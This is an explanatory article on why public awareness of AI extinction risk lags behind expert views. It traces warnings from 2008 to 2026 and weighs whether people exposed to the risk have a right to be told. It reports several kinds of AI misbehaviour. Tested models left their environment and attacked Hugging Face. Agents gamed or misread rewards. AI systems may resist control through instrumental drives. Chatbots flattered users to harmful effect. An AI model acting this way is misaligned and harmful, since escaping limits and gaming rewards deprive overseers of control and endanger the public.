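# Public awareness of the risks of AI development: why it lags behind expert knowledge, and whether those affected should be told

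## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Public awareness of AI risk is the extent to which people outside the AI field know about the harms that advanced AI could cause, including human extinction. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing, suggested that machines might escape human control. Discussion stayed mostly among specialists for decades, until warnings from inside the AI companies reached many millions of people in the summer and autumn of 2026.

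A common complaint is that researchers understand the serious risks on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) but few other people do, and that those who would bear the consequences ought to know. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column illustrated the gap in understanding with two imagined characters. One is a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, and cannot see why people make so much of it. The other is a data scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, who watches AI improve all day and spends the evenings discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind.

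### Three claims in one

The complaint combines a factual, a causal and a moral claim, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The factual claim is that public awareness lags behind expert knowledge. Surveys of both groups can test this. The word "knowledge" assumes that experts broadly agree and have good grounds for their views, in which case the public is missing information. If experts are deeply divided, the gap is between two sets of opinions, and it is much less clear what the public would learn by catching up.

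The causal claim explains why public awareness lags behind expert knowledge. One explanation is that nobody has given people the facts. This is a form of what social scientists call the deficit model, the assumption that the public disagrees with scientists because it lacks facts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, suggested that insiders understate their fears in public. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and voice fear in private. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A leaflet might supply missing facts, but it would do little to persuade people who have heard the warnings and do not believe them, and it would not stop companies from softening their own statements.

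The moral claim is that the people at risk should be told. No survey can establish this, and it does not follow from the other two claims. Someone may accept that the public knows little about the risks and still think a warning would only frighten people. Even people who knew every detail could have a grievance if nobody had asked their permission.

### The vocabulary

Developers and studies define AGI differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. For the survey of 111 AI professionals in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined it as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet Field's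 definition and still fail at tasks any office worker can do, so two people may disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they expect the same systems.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) sets out the usual account of how AGI would lead to it, which is recursive self-improvement. An AI that can do AI research as well as its makers would design a better successor, that successor would design a better one still, and the pace of progress would soon stop depending on human researchers. I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

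Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. It is difficult because developers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. An algorithm adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell what the system has learned to aim at simply by inspecting those settings. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In an example from Brookings, an agent rewarded for collecting points in a racing game went round in circles picking up points without finishing the race. An agent may also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such errors are harmless in a game, but if a system could outwit its overseers,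 people might never get the chance to correct them.

Bengio and colleagues also use "alignment" more broadly, to include the intentions and values of users, communities or society as a whole. The distinction matters here because a system that perfectly obeyed its developer could still do great harm to everyone else.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. Survey questions often combine the two outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, uses the standard wording, which groups extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A percentage from such a question covers both outcomes, not just the death of all humans.

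P(doom), researchers' shorthand for a person's own probability of an AI catastrophe, is the loosest of these terms. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained to outsiders that "doom" is a catch-all for several different disasters. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the same company, said more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. The extremes Field cites are 99% for an existential catastrophe, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, another pioneer. These estimates are not all directly comparable, because Amodei's may include futures in which most people live and Hubinger's covers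 only the next decade.

A p(doom) is a person's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, like a forecaster's odds on a war. An airline's accident rate is measured from a long record of flights, but there is no record of past superintelligences to count. Axios reported that inside a lab, 10% can express enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. The outsiders' reading has some merit, because an engineer who honestly cannot get the odds of a crash below one in ten has a reason to keep the aircraft on the ground, whether those odds are measured or estimated.

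### The harms at issue

People who warn about AI have different risks in mind. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that people can regain it only at extreme cost or not at all. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for this: a system able to undermine control, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Misuse means people using AI for cyberattacks, fraud or biological weapons. Another risk is concentration of power. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a scientific body established by the UN General Assembly, warned that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian capture. Economists disagree about job loss, with some expecting new work to replace the old and others expecting wages and employment to fall a long way. The panel also describes harms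 that are already occurring, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes, and chatbots whose flattery of users' beliefs has been linked to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal. These present harms have victims and records, while the case for loss of control relies on laboratory studies and theory. The variety of risks makes awareness harder to measure, because a person who fears for her job is aware of an AI risk, but a different one from the risk Coxon resigned over.

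### Awareness, concern and understanding

Unprompted awareness means naming AI as a danger when the survey question does not mention AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed Americans on this since December 2022, asks respondents to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts "robots" or "computers" as a mention of AI, but not "technology". The test is strict because it leaves out anyone who would have listed AI fourth and anyone who expects AI to ruin lives without causing extinction. The Observatory calls the method rough.

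Prompted concern means saying you are worried about AI when a survey question raises it. Some polls fall between prompted and unprompted concern. For example, Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a YouGov series in which people pick likely causes of extinction from a list that includes AI, so they only need to recognise the danger, not think of it themselves.

Understanding means being able to explain how a harm would come about, which is different from having heard of it or fearing it. It is the hardest of the three to test because someone has to read and judge the answers.

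Suppose a pollster asks Marta, a school secretary in Ohio, to name three things that could wipe out humanity. She says nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, and the pollster records her as unaware of AI risk. Later he asks how worried she is about AI, and she says "very". When he asks what she thinks might happen, she isn't sure, but she saw something about robots. Marta has prompted concern without unprompted awareness or understanding. A newspaper could accurately quote her answers to support the claim that the public overlooks the danger or the claim that the public dreads it. Real respondents have been rather like her. *Scary Robots*, a survey from 2019, found that only 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, although the most common visions of its future made people anxious.

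People can also understand the argument without being concerned. An engineer may be able to explain every step of a takeover scenario and still find it absurd, so understanding cannot mean agreeing with the people who give the warnings.

Something is common knowledge in a population when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Worry about AI can be widespread and still have no political effect if each worried person believes that he is the only one. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. One of its stated aims was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took the severe risks seriously.

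### Who counts as an expert

"The researchers" in the complaint could refer to any of several groups. Staff at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, see new systems weeks before the public does, along with early data on their successors. They also have a stake in their employer's reputation, and some readers took Hubinger's statement for marketing. Academic AI researchers are more independent, but many work on problems far from AGI and have never studied the arguments about it. Most of Field's respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on.

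Safety specialists know those arguments best. They are also self-selected, since people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to spend a career on it. Field found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Studying safety may have made experts more concerned, or they may have studied it because they were already concerned. His sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, so his data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

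What experts believe about AI risk depends on who counts as an expert. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of those who answered an open question about their greatest worry named existential risk. Respondents may take that risk seriously without naming it as their greatest worry, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that researchers as a group know of a catastrophe and the public does not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that another large survey had left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose attendees might well have answered differently. The category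 of expert is loose even in the 2023 statement, whose organisers list Amodei among the "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, among the "Other Notable Figures".

The worried experts also claim to know less than the complaint suggests. According to the UN (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said when its report was released that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. He was describing the limits of current knowledge, which a person can do without predicting disaster.

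### Who is affected

In the strongest version of the complaint, the people affected are everyone alive. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Altman with a taxi driver who wants to jump his car across a drawbridge as it opens. The driver asks his passengers first, but Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks are at stake. Some philosophers would also count all future generations, but Häggström leaves them out because the living are numerous enough for his argument.

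Most of those eight billion live outside the countries that build the systems. The UN panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, and that most governments lack the expertise to assess the most capable ones. Unlike an American, a Kenyan who learns of the danger has no vote over legislators who could regulate the developers. Even good polls of Americans describe only a small part of the affected population.

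Informed consent, in the medical sense, is permission from a person who knows the risks and is free to refuse. Häggström concedes that hardly any large project could go ahead if each of eight billion people could veto it. He asks instead for collective consent, which a population gives through a legitimate procedure such as an election, and which no individual can veto.

### Four positions

The dispute has four main positions, and a person can hold more than one. Häggström and others object to risk imposition (exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not it occurs) and hold that those exposed have a right to be told. Sceptics of mass warnings believe they can do more harm than good, for instance by leaving people anxious and unsure what to do, as Fortune (2026) complained the September posts did. Other critics hold that talk of extinction goes beyond what experts know and distracts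 from harms already under way. Advocates of public participation think that people lack power over AI more than they lack information about it, and want them to have a say in what companies build.

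## How warnings moved from researchers to the public, 2008 to 2026

Until about 2014, the people who argued about extinction from AI mostly wrote for one another. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with quite different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. This was an early version of instrumental convergence, the idea that most of Field's respondents had at most heard of. In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, argued that AI was a cause for worry in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky launched the web forum LessWrong in 2009, and its members discussed the problem for years. They got used to estimating the probability of extinction, and they could argue about an estimate without having to wonder whether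 the person who gave it was selling something.

Bostrom brought the argument to a wider audience in 2014 with *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Neither man was an AI researcher, which made their warnings easy to dismiss. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he worried about killer robots about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars.

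In 2017, researchers and lab leaders endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for safe and beneficial AI. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the supporters included LeCun and others who doubt that AI poses an existential risk. An outsider could not have told from the list of names who expected a catastrophe and who dismissed the idea.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people had tried the technology for themselves. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell backed it, but no leading lab stopped training. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control"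 AI development* reported that some of the letter's supposed signatories quickly denied any involvement.

Hinton left Google in May. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) writes that he left to speak freely about the risks, and that he told The New York Times he no longer believed general AI was decades away. Unlike Musk or Hawking, he had spent his career on the methods that made the new systems work.

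On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Time reported that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it, along with Hinton and hundreds of others. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the short statement was meant to make this easier. It gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people who disagreed about all of these could still sign it.

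Unlike a private survey, a public list of signatures can create common knowledge, because each signer sees the other names and knows that the others can see his. But it does so only among people who read the list. Governments took notice, and in November 2023 Britain brought ministers and the heads of the leading labs together at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety. Ordinary politics reacted much more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders later cited the statement at a panel of American and Chinese scientists and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. His *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* made the same complaint about the media and the general population.

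### Resignations and a bestseller

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work with him, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg thinks much of the public took the departures for an internal company story because they followed a boardroom fight in which Altman had briefly lost his job. A few weeks after the departures, 13 current and former lab employees published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". The Hill reported their complaint that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

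In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the New York Times bestseller list. They hold that if any company or country builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They put this conclusion in the title in plain words and did not use the probabilities found in forum discussions.

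The Future of Life Institute followed in October with a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories in its newsletter, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The call gave the public a say in whether the work should go on, whereas the 2023 statement had asked leaders to treat the risk of extinction as a priority.

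### January to August 2026

In early 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He wrote that humanity was about to gain almost unimaginable power and might not be mature enough to use it. But he also distanced himself from "doomerism". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he believed doomerism had peaked between 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language.

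Two weeks later, on 9 February, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team and posted his farewell letter on X. He wrote that "the world is in peril", not just from AI but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* reports that he planned to take a degree in poetry. NDTV called the letter rather cryptic and noted its references to the poets Rilke and William Stafford. Commentators were left to work out whether he was accusing Anthropic of anything.

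The companies then began to sound alarmed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports the sequence. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused training for a time. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made similar announcements about a week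 apart, and that both suspended some evaluations while they added safeguards. The public now had an actual breach at a named company to consider, whereas earlier warnings had been about what might happen.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, lab employees published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The count was over 1,200 on 29 July (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers, 267 people, withheld their names.

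The signers asked for less than the headlines suggested. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

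They turned to the government because of what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs are racing, and both would prefer to slow down together. If one slows alone, it loses customers and staff to the other, and the dangerous system arrives anyway. Each lab is therefore better off racing, whatever its rival does. To slow down together, they need someone to check that both have slowed and hold them to it, and experts told Nolan that no single lab could do this.

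The petition's wording was cautious, and Nolan found it slightly vague. An outsider could have read it without learning that some signers were afraid of dying. The comments that 70 signers had added by the end of the first day were blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Some politicians took up the warnings that summer. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders sent a letter asking Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to "stand by your words" and pause (first reported in Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). On 3 September, he announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill would also stop advanced development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place (summary from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders).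 In the same week, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pace among themselves. They described coordinated pacing as probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe (joint statement, published by the New York State Assembly, 2026).

### Coxon, Hubinger and the number

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On X he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

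His argument was more careful than its most quoted lines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that the researcher thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision alone, an objection that would still apply if everyone had read his post.

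Within hours Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, also backed Coxon. He wrote that, in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were, though this was his impression and he gave no figures for it. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that such people keep building because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that less responsible developers would otherwise get there first.

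Hubinger's number was ordinary to anyone who had followed the subject. It was close to that of Hinton, who told the BBC that week that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Axios reported that an online panic broke out when millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate such odds. Much of the shock came from how routine this was. The public learned of the danger and of insiders' long familiarity with it on the same day, and the obvious next question was why anyone was still building AI.

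Others suspected a sales pitch. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many readers took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or a calculated use of fear. Coxon had expected the charge and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so gave up a stake in the company whose valuation he was supposedly inflating. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which gave him a financial interest in the industry, but a warning like his would be an odd way to promote it. Even the newsletter Interconnects, which considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, took Coxon to be sincere.

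### How far the posts travelled

Lichtenberg calls Leike's resignation post nearly identical to Coxon's and compares the audiences that Leike, Coxon and Sharma reached. The view count on Coxon's post rose so fast that any figure for it needs a date. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), a newsletter of 9 September, gives 104 million views in its text, but its embedded copy of the post shows 70 million.

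| Post on X | Views | Time of count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not stated; figure published 10 September 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, 9 February 2026 | About 1 million | Afternoon of 9 February 2026 | Particle.news, citing Forbes |
| Sharma, 9 February 2026 | About 1 million | Within 48 hours of posting | Lichtenberg |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 100 million | Overnight to 9 September 2026 | MPR News |
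| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 115 million | Evening of 9 September 2026 | Mills |
| Coxon, 8 September 2026 | Over 150 million | Afternoon of 10 September 2026 | Fortune |

After about a day, Coxon's post had more than a hundred times as many views as Sharma's had after two days, and about nineteen times as many as Leike's. The gap with Leike would probably be larger if both posts were compared at the same age, because Leike's may have been accumulating views for more than two years.

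The figures count views rather than people. MPR News wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people, but X adds a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views, and some people will have scrolled past. The warnings also differed. Leike complained about priorities at one company and Sharma about the state of the world, while Coxon said outright that the people building AI thought it might kill everybody.

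### Washington reacts

Members of both parties responded within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, renewed his push for an AI kill switch. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of the House, Rozen reported for Reuters. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reported.

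The most promising legislation was a bill that Cruz was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Sources told Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that nothing else had a chance of passing before 2027. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the bill as motivated largely by Coxon's resignation. But Rozen reports that Thune had already spent "quite a while" on the legislation by late July, which was weeks before Coxon's post. The resignation therefore cannot fully explain the bill, though the post may have given it momentum.

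The administration was less receptive to the warnings. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that the free market, together with industry and government, could reduce the harms. He spoke while the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a legal dispute over military use of the company's models. The Next Web also reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, wanted Anthropic's stock market listing halted until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

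### The call to slow down

In July Amodei signed a request for tools that might be needed one day. Less than seven weeks later, on 12 September, he published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his reason, a worry that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents like the ones in the July incident could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

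He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, with an office, a badge and a company laptop, so they could watch safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would do this whether or not anyone else did. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, though he acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, called for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked.

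Musk, who owns a rival lab and sells Anthropic computing capacity, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he had also told Fortune that OpenAI would put off its own stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also counted leaders at Google among supporters of a coordinated slowdown.

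Some calls to slow AI development were not calls for a pause. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes Altman as saying progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He thought monitoring and working through a model's safety case would take time but be worth it. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and other technology leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

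Critics still suspected the labs' motives, but few now accused Amodei of exaggerating how powerful his products were. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. His point about permission has some merit, because a lab that believes its next model might be catastrophic can decline to build it. The labs answered that they faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival would build it if they did not.

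President Trump rejected the calls on 13 September, saying the warnings were exaggerated and blaming "negative forces", which he did not identify. His main reason, quoted by NPR, was that the United States led China and "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also warned that hurried regulation would lose the race, and wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. Trump repeated his objection the next day and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Their argument could hold even if the danger was real, because if China would build the same systems anyway, an American slowdown might leave the risk unchanged and give China the lead.

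Garekar thought significant legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Sanders had arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, more than three years after the one-sentence statement. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had an hour between them.

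## The case that people exposed to the risk have a right to be told

Coxon complained that private companies were deciding alone whether to gamble with everyone's lives. The complaint depends on the idea that anyone who exposes other people to a serious danger owes them a justification. People who have never heard of the danger cannot judge that justification, and they cannot object to the danger, prepare for it or vote on it. AI developers are creating the danger and say they know about it, so they owe everyone else a warning.

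This argument holds even if the developers are wrong about the risk. Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, an opinion piece, argues that readers can object to companies that say their product might kill everyone, even if the readers don't believe it will. Similarly, a man who posts a parcel he thinks may explode wrongs the postman by not telling him, even if the parcel turns out to be harmless.

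### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

Philosophers have found it hard to say when one person may endanger another. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick from a high building at somebody below with throwing it without checking whether anybody is there. Either act might kill, but they are different wrongs, and the probability of death does not explain the difference. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm could violate a person's rights. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive through a town where somebody else lives. If only chances above some limit count, the limit needs a justification, and Nozick saw no natural place for one in a tradition that treats even stealing a pin as a violation.

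One response is to treat the right as prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something outweighs it. It is then necessary to say what outweighs it, which the encyclopedia calls the "exemption problem". Smith writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) that many philosophers accept a right against risk imposition but run into "notorious puzzles" when they try to specify it.

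Reciprocity can justify imposing some risks. Drivers endanger each other, and in return all of them get to drive. On this view, a person may have to accept a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. AI fits this view poorly because OpenAI may be endangering a farmer in Kenya who imposes no comparable risk on it, and whether she benefits from its products depends on other people's decisions. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* describes AI risk as an economic externality, a cost that companies can profitably ignore because everyone else bears it, and compares it with the climate risk from fossil fuels.

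A right to be told is easier to defend than a right not to be put at risk. Traffic would stop if drivers were forbidden to endanger anyone, but it continues when they have to signal before they turn. People don't want a warning about every small risk, such as each car in town, so the right should apply only above some threshold. A risk that its own creators put at 10% is above any threshold a reasonable person would set.

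### Three reasons to tell people

One reason to tell people about a risk is respect for them as persons. A doctor tells a patient about a tumour even when there is no treatment, because it is her life and she may want to decide how to spend what is left of it. The consent requirement in medicine even lets a patient with no expertise block some treatments that many expert physicians want to give her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out. If respect is the reason, developers owe people a warning even when it won't help them avoid the harm.

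Another reason to tell people is that a warning may be useful. A worker who expects to lose her job can retrain, but a household can do almost nothing to prepare for extinction, so a warning about extinction is useful mainly if it leads people to press for political action. Hinton said that he and others were "trying to wake people up" so that the public "pressures politicians to do something about it", according to Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*. Critics of mass warnings think they can leave people frightened and no safer. If the evidence shows that the critics are right, this reason no longer holds.

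The remaining reason is democratic legitimacy. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the principle that people should have input into public decisions that affect them. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) apply a similar principle to the pursuit of AGI itself. They argue that letting a few companies pursue it unilaterally is "self-evidently undemocratic", and that a company's board cannot represent the societies its product will transform. They write that most public debate has been about guardrails, when the first question is whether people want AGI at all. They cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

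Their concern goes beyond extinction. AGI that did every task better than people would also be better at governing, and people might hand over one decision after another until they no longer ruled themselves. A developer who warned only about extinction would leave out a risk that voters might care about just as much.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates instrumental reasons for democratic control, which depend on its results, from non-instrumental ones, which do not, and criticizes advocates for not always making clear which they mean. If people who were told about the risks voted for more risk than the companies now take, telling them would have made everyone less safe, and the instrumental argument would count against it. Someone who cares about respecting people would still want them told. A believer in democracy might take either position,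 depending on whether she values votes because voters choose well or because ruling people without asking them is a kind of domination.

### The taxi at the drawbridge

Häggström starts from the respect a driver owes his passengers. In his example, you are in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane person would refuse.

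Häggström wrote this in August 2025, when Altman was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Häggström lists three differences between the cases: nobody has a reliable probability for the AI catastrophe; the stakes are far larger, with eight billion lives at risk and much good to be gained; and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask. He thinks all three mean that Altman should show even more restraint than the driver.

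The taxi story is right that the passengers should be asked, but it is less clear about the stakes. Most of its force comes from the reward being a trivial five minutes. If the passengers were rushing a dying child to hospital, some of them might accept a 1% risk. People who expect AI to cure diseases think their situation is more like this second case. But that makes it more important to ask, because the passengers may disagree about how much reaching the hospital is worth.

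The fact that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 does not settle whether the decision to release it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a heavy transport that crosses an unreinforced bridge with a 50% chance of collapse. The bridge holds, but most people still think that someone should have reinforced it.

### How much risk is too much

Häggström does not ask for zero risk. He would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, since crossing a street is far more dangerous than that. He even thinks that crossing a street has a greater chance than 10⁻³⁰ of starting a global catastrophe, because chance meetings and a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. Somewhere above 10⁻³⁰ there is a line, and he tries one in a million:

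8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths

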